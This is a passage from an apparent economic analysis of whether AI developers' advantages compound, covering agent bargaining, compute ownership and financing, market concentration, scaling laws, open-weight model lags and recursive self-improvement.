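In Tullock's formula, two equally capable contestants get half each, however high the exponent m is. An advantage from buying a better agent should therefore disappear once the other side buys the same one. Commercial models are available to anyone who pays, unlike the best site next to a stock exchange, so the advantage could disappear quickly.

But recent agents can still differ from one another. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI negotiators, Doubao 2.0 Pro settled after about two rounds and scored 0.55 on a measure of the gain it captured. GLM 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 bargained for four or five rounds and scored at least 0.75. The choice of model mattered more than the type of opponent. Differences this large could give some people a lasting advantage if others keep choosing weaker agents, and the fairness ratings in *Project Deal* suggest that they might.

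If both sides choose well, much of the gain may go to the developer. In a $10,000 deal where a better agent moves the price by 2 percent, the buyer would pay up to $200 for the agent, and the seller would pay up to $200 to cancel the buyer's advantage. Once both have it, the price is back where it started, and the developer could have collected as much as $400. Competition between developers would push the fee down, unless one of them had a clearly better agent. Contests among customers can therefore give the leading developer a high b even when no customer ends up ahead. A developer could also keep its best system for its own trading, in which case rivals could not catch up by buying it.

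### Could gains this small compound?

No one in these bargaining experiments could reinvest their gains, so whether such gains compound has to be calculated from assumptions. Suppose a family spends $10,000 a year on things with negotiable prices, and a better agent saves it 2 percent, or $200. If the family invests that $200 each year at 5 percent interest, it has about $13,300 after thirty years. The interest compounds, but the bargaining advantage is still worth $200 a year.

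The same 2 percent saving matters more to a business with thin margins. A firm with $100 million of capital might make $5 million in profit and buy $60 million of supplies each year. Saving 2 percent on those supplies raises its profit by $1.2 million, or almost a quarter. If it reinvests all its profit, and sales and purchases rise in line with its capital, it grows by 6.2 percent a year instead of 5. After thirty years it is about 40 percent larger than an otherwise identical rival, but only if the rival uses the worse agent the whole time. Because the saving stays at 2 percent as the firm grows, it raises the growth rate but not the loop elasticity.

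A fixed fee could raise the elasticity by giving larger buyers larger percentage savings. If the better agent costs an extra $100,000 a year and saves 2 percent, it pays for itself only in firms that buy more than $5 million of supplies a year. Those firms would use it and grow faster than smaller ones. Charging by the token weakens this effect, because a small firm pays only for the negotiations it needs. The size of each deal would still matter. An agent that costs $5 more per negotiation and saves 2 percent is worth using for a $1,000 purchase, where it saves $20, but not for a $100 one, where it saves $2.

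## How income turns into computing power

An AI developer with money to reinvest usually rents its compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They pay cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which buy the chips and put them in data centers. Part of a developer's income therefore becomes a cloud company's income, and the cloud company decides how many chips to buy for the following years.

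### Who owns compute and who uses it

Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 63 percent of the world's total in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. The estimate misses some owners and measures chips by their top speed, in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The five companies are also rivals, and their combined share can rise without any one of them pulling ahead of the other four.

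The largest owners are not always the largest users. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but its developer, Google DeepMind, has to share that with Google's cloud customers and its recommendation systems. Epoch AI puts the compute that five leading developers used in December 2025 at:

| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
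| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

These add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total in operation at about 16 million if chips take three months to go from sale to use, and about 12 million if they take six. The five developers would have 38 percent of the total in the first case and 51 percent in the second. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, open-weight models and other kinds of AI, such as systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

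The leading developers' share of the world's AI compute is growing. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's probably grew faster, while the world total tripled in 2025. At the end of 2025, the two companies together used 15 to 20 percent of the total. If they start from 20 percent and keep quadrupling while the world total triples each year, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the chip industry. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling every year would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI hardware annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

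Rising compute prices can slow the loop before then. By May 2026, the hourly cost of renting a chip had risen about 30 percent that year, and Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. When compute is more expensive, each dollar of reinvested income buys fewer chips, which lowers s in the equation dK/dt = sK^φ. Smaller rivals that rent in the same market also pay the higher price.

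Rough estimates suggest that Anthropic, the smaller company, has narrowed OpenAI's relative lead in compute. Anthropic spent just over 40 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in both 2024 and 2025, but by the end of 2025 it was using about 70 percent as much compute.

A developer with few customers can also rent its chips to one with many. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data center, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A developer that buys many chips early may therefore earn income by renting them to a rival, which gains the capability they provide.

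### Spending ahead of income

Anthropic's latest accounts show that a company's spending can exceed its income even when revenue is growing quickly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from the company's amended filing. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, but an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed this mainly to $5.0 billion for compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. The donation charges used no cash, and without them the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

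Short-term compute matters more for the loop. Anthropic says it costs significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts. A developer that orders too little in advance has to pay this premium or turn customers away, while one that orders too much has to pay for idle chips. The faster demand grows, the harder it is to order the right amount, and a company with plenty of cash can better afford to order too much.

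Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to the amended version of the filing. About $121.3 billion of that is for Google's cloud. Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion of compute commitments from the first version. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments lies outside the $895.4 billion total.

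The contracts run for up to two decades. Spread evenly over twenty years, the $895.4 billion would be about $45 billion a year, or about two thirds of current annual revenue. If most of the payments fall due in the first ten years, Anthropic will need much more revenue or much more outside money. Nolan reports that the company had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and credit at the end of September, which would cover about three years of payments at $45 billion a year.

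Capital spending on AI as a whole was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Epoch AI estimates that the cloud companies' capital spending has been growing by about 70 percent a year and now takes most of their operating profits. A company can't sustain that growth from profits alone unless its profits grow nearly as fast. If it spends 80 percent of its operating profit one year, and the next year spending rises by 70 percent and profit by 20 percent, it will spend 113 percent of its profit. It then has to use savings, borrow or sell shares.

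Some of the borrowing is done by separate companies set up for the purpose. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter by capefearadvisors based on the filings of Anthropic's suppliers, describes one that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom, which also makes money from the chips, would bear part of the loss.

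Suppliers also invest directly in the developer. Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares, between 2023 and 2025. In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Some of the suppliers' money therefore comes back to them as sales. Such a deal can get chips to a developer that could not yet pay for them, but the supplier could lose its investment and a large customer at the same time.

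### What outside money does to the loop

Outside money changes the loop elasticity. Let w be the share of a developer's new investment that comes from its own income, and let ε be the percentage rise in outside funding when its stock of compute rises by one percent. The elasticity of its total investment is then

φ(total) = wφ + (1 − w)ε.

When most of a developer's money comes from outside, investors' preferences can matter more than customers' payments. If a developer pays for a fifth of its new compute from its own income and φ is 1.2, that income alone would make a lead grow. If investors slightly favor larger developers, with ε = 0.5, the total is 0.64 and the lead shrinks. If they strongly favor the leader, with ε = 1.5, the total is 1.44 and the lead grows.

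Investors can also fund a company that has no compute. xAI started in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model ranked third in a popular comparison of chatbots. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, take this as a sign that the frontier is open to anyone willing to spend enough. Outside money lets an entrant skip the slow early turns of the loop, when a small stock of compute earns a small income. If φ is above 1, it can also raise the entrant's stock above the threshold set by depreciation.

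The price of that money depends on what investors expect. According to AllMind, Anthropic raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion that September. In the second round, it sold about 7 percent of the company for roughly two and a half times its annual revenue at the time. If investors had valued it at half as much, the same stake would have raised $6.5 billion, even with the same models and customers.

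A fall in expectations would hurt young developers more than those with other income. Google can pay for DeepMind's compute out of profits from search and advertising, while a young developer would still owe rent on its long contracts after its investors left. Easy funding may therefore keep many developers in the market for years, and if funding suddenly became scarce, only the few with other income might remain. Korinek and Vipra describe a similar pattern among digital platforms, where many firms lost money for years before the losses forced most of them out.

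### Could the market tip?

A market tips when one firm or a very small group ends up with nearly all the customers. Korinek and Vipra see a risk of this in AI because training is expensive but serving another customer is cheap. If a model costs $1 billion to train, the training costs $100 per customer with 10 million customers and $20 with 50 million. These economies of scale let the larger seller charge less and still make a profit. AI also has economies of scope, since one model can edit text, plan a holiday and find mistakes in computer code, and each new use helps pay for the same training.

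The number of developers that can survive depends on both the size of the market and the cost of training. If customers pay $60 billion a year beyond the cost of serving them, and each developer must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier, there is room for six. If the market doubles to $120 billion and the cost of staying at the frontier triples to $30 billion, there is room for four. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra could not tell which would grow faster. In a single year since then, Anthropic's revenue has grown twelvefold, while OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026. But Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock pay and the donation charges, fell from 19 to 15 percent between the second and third quarters, so its costs were growing faster than its revenue.

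Users' data may reinforce a lead. A popular product collects more conversations and corrections, its developer uses them to improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra accept that this happens but say that such data are not the main source of better models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans's result that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the benefit of each extra piece of data falls steeply enough. For example, if quality rises with the amount of data to the power 0.1, a developer with ten times as much data has a model only 26 percent better.

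Habit may protect a market leader more than data does, because users who know one product and have built their work around it are slow to leave. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Lock-in could explain this increase, but so could models becoming able to do far more work that customers wanted to pay for.

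Cloud companies could also tip the market in favour of their own models. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models, and Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use this position to stifle OpenAI. OpenAI has since signed contracts with Google and Amazon, which weakens the threat. But both also have their own AI models, so a developer that rents from several clouds may still depend on its competitors for compute.

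### Leaders come and go

At the end of 2023, 69 percent of spending on generative AI went to OpenAI's models, sold by either OpenAI or Microsoft. By September 2024, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, which had been far ahead of all others a year earlier. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracks the market through 2025 with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers can buy access to hundreds of models.

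The leading developer on OpenRouter changed several times in 2025. Anthropic's share of all tokens reached half early in the year, Google's passed 40 percent by the middle of the year, and xAI then took share from both with a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. The ten most used models in December made up about 60 percent of usage, and none of them had existed in February.

Some of this turnover is less threatening to a leader than it looks. When Anthropic released a new version of its Sonnet model, most of the new model's users came from the previous Sonnet, so the company kept those customers even as the old model lost its place. OpenRouter's data also overstate how easily buyers switch, because the service exists to make switching easy and many of its users are young companies. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share using more than one model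 in a given month rose from about 25 to 50 percent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still gave over 90 percent of their usage to a single model.

Prices are stronger evidence against a lasting advantage. The lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about a thousand in two years. Open-weight models, which any cloud company can run, cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar test scores. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis repeat both findings in the 2026 journal version of their paper. A developer can't rely for long on income from a capability that its rivals have matched, so it has to keep paying for new ones.

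Yet the average price that customers paid per token barely changed during 2025, because they kept switching to better models. Open-weight models' share of usage rose from about 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December. Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and buyers may also care about privacy, support or qualities that the tests don't measure. The number of companies selling closed models stayed at ten from April on, while dozens of new firms entered with open ones. Entry was therefore much easier in the cheap part of the market than at the frontier.

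Price cuts directly affect how much a provider can reinvest. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one provider lowers its price for a model by one percent, usage of that model rises by slightly more than one percent, so the provider's revenue barely changes. Some of that extra usage comes from other sellers, so if they all cut prices, the industry's revenue would probably fall in the short run. Nolan reports from Anthropic's filing that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off the company's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, so rising usage had a much larger effect than lower prices.

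### Firms that use AI

The same questions arise among companies that buy AI. A large retailer or bank might use AI better than its small competitors, earn more and invest the extra income. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a draft paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models firms that must pay a fixed cost before they can use AI. At first, only large firms find this worthwhile. As AI improves or becomes cheaper, those firms use more of it and gain market share, but smaller firms also start to use it and win some of that share back. In the model, concentration rises until about 15 percent of firms use AI and then falls. Concentration still peaks and then falls when firms can improve their AI with their own data, which should help the largest ones.

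American data fit this pattern loosely. Between 2010 and 2018, industries where the share of job advertisements listing AI skills grew faster also became more concentrated. Growth one standard deviation higher was associated with an extra 8 percentage points in the largest firm's share of sales. Between 2019 and 2025, there was almost no link between growth in AI hiring and concentration. But in both periods, industries that adopted AI faster also had a larger rise in markups, the margin of prices over costs. Large firms can therefore earn more on each sale, and have more to reinvest, even when they stop gaining market share.

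The forecast that concentration will now fall is less secure than the shape of the curve. Firooz and colleagues rely on a survey in which 18 percent of American firms use AI, but in their fitted model only 15.2 percent do, which is almost exactly where concentration peaks. The model also compares fixed states of the economy, so it does not track firms as they reinvest their profits. And it assumes that new AI suppliers enter whenever entry is profitable, which rules out the tipping that Korinek and Vipra worry about.

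*When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026) does include reinvestment. In its model, a firm's output depends on its workers and on assets such as data, compute and know-how. Its profit is proportional to those assets raised to the power η/(1 − γ), where η and γ are the exponents on assets and labour in production. This power works like φ. Chen and Meng set γ at 0.55 and estimate that AI raises η from 0.14 to 0.32, which raises the power from 0.32 to 0.72. A firm with ten times another's assets would earn about twice as much profit before AI and about five times as much with it.

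Profits therefore become more unequal when AI arrives, but the process is not self-reinforcing, because the power is still below 1. For the power to exceed 1, η would have to exceed 0.45. Chen and Meng suggest that a fall in γ, as AI replaces workers, could also raise the power above 1, but in their formula a lower γ reduces it. With γ at 0.45, η would have to exceed 0.55.

The figure of 0.72 comes from fitting the model to six published results about workers and firms, so it does not measure the loop among AI developers. It also depends on AI needing more of a firm's own assets than older ways of working did. If cheap open-weight models let a firm use AI without much data or compute of its own, the model predicts that η will fall and the profit gap between large and small firms will narrow.

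## How computing power turns into capability, and how fast rivals catch up

Once a developer has its chips, it has to use them to train a better model. In the loop, the exponent a describes how much capability rises with compute. The best evidence on this exponent comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to many training runs and use to predict how good a larger model will be.

### What ten times more compute buys

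Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text. Their error is called the loss: the lower the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next, the higher its loss. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this formula for the loss L of a model trained efficiently with C calculations:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

The 1.7 is a floor, because even a perfect model could not know exactly how a writer will continue a sentence. Only the rest, the reducible loss, responds to compute. It falls by about 30 percent with every tenfold increase, and 30 percent of a shrinking number is less each time:

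| Calculations | Loss before | Loss after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10^20 to 10^21 | 2.550 | 2.295 | 0.255 |
| From 10^25 to 10^26 | 1.843 | 1.800 | 0.043 |

At the compute price Gundlach and colleagues use, the upper row starts from a $1,000 training run and the lower row from a $100 million one. The lower row adds 100,000 times as much compute as the upper row but reduces the loss by a sixth as much. A model with a loss of 2.55 is about as uncertain as someone guessing among 13 equally likely tokens. Ten times more compute reduces the number of equally likely tokens from 13 to 10 in the upper row and from 6.3 to 6.0 in the lower row.

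These numbers don't determine the loop elasticity, because customers don't pay directly for lower loss. Halving the reducible loss takes almost 90 times as much compute, so if income depended only on loss, a lead would grow only if each halving multiplied income by more than that. That requirement is steep but not absurd, since OpenAI's revenue has risen almost in step with its compute, although better algorithms and growing demand also helped.

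### Will cheap models catch up?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that diminishing returns will eventually erase most of the biggest spenders' advantage. They compare a "meek" developer, which always has $1,000 to train a model, with a leader that starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Better chips give both developers 1.4 times as many calculations per dollar each year, and better algorithms make each calculation worth 2.8 times as much. Effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year for the meek developer and 14-fold for the leader. After t years, the gap between their losses is

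0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)).

| Years | Leader's budget | Meek developer's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | $1,000 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $46,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | $1,000 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years. By then the leader is so close to the floor that it has less left to gain than the meek developer. The timing of the peak is uncertain, because under an older scaling law with an exponent of 0.057 it comes after about ten years.

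Only the absolute gap shrinks. The meek developer's reducible loss is about 7 times the leader's after ten years and 19 times after fifteen, so the relative gap keeps growing. Whether the leader still has an advantage worth paying for depends on which gap customers care about.

People who only want to use AI catch up faster than people who want to train it. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model of given quality falls ninefold a year. Someone who can run a model ten times larger for the same money gets the benefit of about a hundred times more training compute. This gain stops once they are running the best model available.

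The data support the claim about users better than the one about developers. Among commercial models, those costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have moved much closer to the best models at any price. To compare training budgets, Gundlach and colleagues had to use the size of open-weight models as a rough proxy for compute. They found a gap that looks constant or even growing, but they call the result inconclusive.

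### When small differences in loss matter

Long tasks can turn a small difference in error rate into a large difference in results. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right and one that gets 99.9 percent right look almost the same on a single step. On a task of 100 steps that allows no mistakes, the first succeeds 37 percent of the time and the second 90 percent.

Gundlach and colleagues model tasks with many steps by raising a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to the power of the number of steps. The leader's advantage then lasts longer but still disappears eventually. That result depends on holding the number of steps fixed. If the chance of failing a step is instead proportional to the reducible loss, then after fifteen years the leader's model could handle tasks about 19 times as long as the meek developer's. If customers also keep asking for longer tasks, those with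 the longest projects would have only the leader as a supplier, even though customers with short jobs would see no difference between the two models.

Average loss can also hide rare but valuable skills. Very little ordinary text contains arithmetic, so a model that learns to add improves its average only slightly. Gundlach and colleagues suggest another way to measure the gap between two models, based on how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which one predicts it better, with a 5 percent chance of error. By their formula, the observer would need about 13 tokens at the peak of the gap and about 80 after fifteen years, and a human reader would need more. They take the increase as a sign of convergence, but 80 tokens is still only a short paragraph.

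The argument's most serious weakness is that it assumes a fixed training objective. The floor exists because the model is imitating a fixed body of human text. Developers now also train models on text that other models wrote and use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. A model trained in these ways can acquire skills that are not in the human text. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their argument holds in that case. They also exclude contests, where a small lead can win most of the prize. In board games, a player whose compute grows exponentially might keep extending its lead until both sides approach perfect play.

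### Falling costs help leaders too

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) start from the same falling costs but reach a different conclusion. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard set of photographs cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Such a fall has an access effect, which is that more people can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which is that those who could already afford that level can reach a higher one.

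They imagine a large investor, a medium-sized company and a small research group, each with a constant budget. As costs fall, the investor is the first to build a model with some new capability. The company follows, then the research group, but by then the investor has moved on to something else. At the rates of progress that Gundlach and colleagues assume, an actor with a hundredth of the investor's budget would stay about 3.4 years behind indefinitely.

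Pilz and colleagues agree that a leader loses its advantage when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s, so a better model now adds almost nothing. Similarly, an app that responds to a fixed list of voice commands gains nothing from recognizing rarer words. By contrast, some abilities appear quite suddenly as models grow, as three-digit addition did. The leader may then have a temporary monopoly on whatever the new ability makes possible.

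Gundlach and colleagues therefore disagree with Pilz and colleagues mainly about whether leaders will run out of valuable things to do with a better model. Gundlach and colleagues' argument implies a ceiling for AI as a whole, while Pilz and colleagues describe ceilings on particular tasks. So far, the market looks more like what Pilz and colleagues describe. Older abilities have become very cheap, but customers have kept moving to better models. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes open models as perpetually catching up because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

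Assuming constant budgets probably understates the leaders' advantage, since they have increased their spending faster than others and can keep their best methods secret. But Pilz and colleagues also assume that everyone must train their own models. A small company that rents a leader's model, or downloads an open-weight one, gets the capability without paying to train it.

### Train once, run many copies

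Compute can have increasing returns in work done, even though it has diminishing returns in loss. Epoch AI argues this on the grounds that a model is trained once and the developer can then run as many copies as the developer's chips allow. Twice as many copies do twice as much work, so output is proportional to the compute used to run them.

Developers can also substitute one kind of compute for the other. With more training, a smaller and cheaper model can do the same job. With less, the model can make up for it by reasoning for longer or trying several answers. Suppose that dividing training compute by x means multiplying running compute by x^c to get the same output. Output must then be proportional to

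I × T^c.

Epoch AI estimates that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, a developer that doubles its chips can double both T and I and get four times the output, because it has twice as many copies and each gets twice as much done per unit of compute.

This can't continue forever, because producing a token always takes some minimum amount of calculation. Swapping one kind of compute for the other also works only over a few orders of magnitude, although a developer that expands both together can stay within that range for longer. More importantly for the loop, revenue may not grow as fast as output. Epoch AI assumes stable prices, but a developer with four times as much work to sell may have to charge less for it. Going by Demirer and colleagues' estimates for individual models, its revenue would then barely rise.

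Open-weight models can also give a follower most of the benefit of training without using its own compute to train. Suppose Harrow had ten times Pell's compute, both used half of it for training, and c was 1. Harrow would produce 100 times as much as Pell. If Pell could download a model as good as Harrow's, it could skip training and use all its chips to run copies. Harrow would then produce only five times as much. Harrow's advantage from training thus depends on how long an equally good open-weight model takes to appear.

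### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI measures this delay with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. For each open-weight model, Epoch AI asks how long ago the best closed model was at about the same level.

Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of 3.5 months between January 2023 and October 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Between January and May 2026, it measured a lag of four months and a score gap of 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Four months is well within the earlier interval, so the increase is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

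The definition of catching up matters more than that change. Because the scores are noisy, Epoch AI counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. To test this, it repeatedly draws random samples of the test results and recalculates the index. The open model has caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. If Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the 2026 lag would be six months.

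The gap between rivals also varies widely around its average. In 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini, an early reasoning model. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, sees this as a cycle in which one developer finds a new method and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up.

The most recent figure is close to the average. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. It had been 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on November 4. A lag measured on release day understates the usual gap, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next open model arrives. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177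 days behind.

A lag in months does not show how much less a model can do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long a person would need. Mozilla, which favours open models, calculates that the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can. If progress sped up, this gap in capability would grow even if the lag stayed the same.

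### Longer lags in some skills

Open-weight models are further behind in finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. In October 2026, Barry compared models on a version of Epoch AI's index for these skills and found a lag of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The lag was also about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

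Long tasks may explain part of the difference. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of the earlier GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it matched a closed model from four months before. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model from almost seven months before. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations. GLM-5.2 may also have stalled because it lacked one particular skill rather than because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

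The trend in cyber skills is unclear. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. But it cautioned that this did not show whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Barry's figure is from after those jumps but comes from a different set of tests.

### What the public scores leave out

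The true lag is probably longer than the general indexes suggest. Developers can tune a model to the questions in a public test, and some questions may end up in the training data by accident. Neither is possible when the tester keeps the questions secret. Epoch AI points to evidence that open-weight models trail closed ones by more on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because open-weight developers tune harder for the public tests.

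Closed developers also don't release every model they have. They may hold one back because it is dangerous, too expensive to sell, or more useful in their own research. A model that is held back can't appear in the index without enough public scores. If a leader finishes a model three months before releasing it, an open model that seems four months behind is seven months behind what the leader can do. Nobody outside the companies knows how large this correction should be, and it could vary between models.

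### Learning from a rival's outputs

Even with these corrections, developers of open-weight models are closer to the frontier than expected from their budgets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. If effective compute at the frontier grows 14-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, a developer with a tenth of the frontier level should be about ten months behind.

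Followers can save some research costs by copying methods. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less training compute. But leaders can copy published methods too, and followers still need time to work out the details and train a new model. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so they have not been able to copy everything they need.

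Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival model's answers to a large number of questions, helps followers more than leaders. Epoch AI thinks it could make a follower's compute several times more effective, though the evidence is patchy. If it made that compute four times as effective, the expected lag in the example would fall from ten months to about four. That is close to the measured lag, but the assumptions are too rough to prove that distillation is the reason.

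Training one model on another's output doesn't take much data. Developers have transferred much of the ability of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, with about 4 billion tokens, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Larger models learn more this way. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition test, compared with 79.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1 itself and only 28.9 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained the same way. The savings from this method also vary by subject, and a model trained this way may do better on familiar tests than on other work. Followers still need their own reinforcement learning to develop reasoning across many kinds of tasks.

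Distillation can bring a follower close to the frontier but is unlikely to take it past the model it learns from. To overtake the leader, the follower would need better methods of its own or more compute. Epoch AI doubts that smaller developers can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, partly because some innovations, including the design behind modern language models, save more compute at larger scale.

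A leader can slow its rivals by keeping its best model private or selling it only to selected customers. But it then gives up some of the income that would have paid for its next round of compute.

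## AI systems that speed up AI research

A leading AI developer that keeps its best model private loses sales, but it can still use the model in its own research. The model helps find training methods that lead to a better model, which can do more of the research. This cycle doesn't require customer revenue, so it can run much faster than one in which the developer must wait for income and new data centers.

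### When research speeds itself up

Let A be software efficiency: when A doubles, a developer needs half as much compute to train a model of the same capability. Let R be research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β).

The exponent λ measures how much faster discoveries come when more researchers work at once. The exponent β measures how quickly discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. If research effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency (A) ends up growing r times as fast as effort, where r = λ/β. When λ is 1, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

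Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If doubling efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research, R rises in proportion to A, and dA/dt becomes proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1. The exponent 1 + λ − β has the same role as φ in the income loop. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses researcher Ajeya Cotra's names for the two outcomes, "foom" for acceleration and "fizzle" for slowing down.

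If λ = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, the length of later doublings depends on r. With r = 2, the next doubling takes 4.2 months and the one after that takes 3, and efficiency would become infinite after about 20 months. With r = 1, every doubling takes six months. With r = 0.5, the next two doublings take 12 and 24 months, even though AI does all the work.

### Estimates of the return to research

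Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that r is probably above 1. According to the summary by Forethought, which published the paper, they compared recent software progress in several areas of computer science with growth in the number of human researchers, and software seemed to improve faster than the research effort grew. They also expect that, soon after AI can do all of AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Progress would therefore speed up suddenly and then keep accelerating, and could produce dramatically better systems within months on the same chips.

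The result depends on how fast software has really been improving. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes r exactly 1. But they also list estimates of yearly progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, that range from 1.5-fold for small models to 3-fold, and one of 10-fold for the whole training process. Estimates of staff growth at the leading developers run from two- to threefold a year. Dividing the logarithms gives:

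| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r if effort triples each year | r if effort doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Published estimates are therefore consistent with either outcome. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the experts' disagreement to flawed data and models. For example, counting only researchers leaves out the compute they use. If compute has grown faster than headcount, total research effort has also grown faster than headcount, and the estimate of r is too high.

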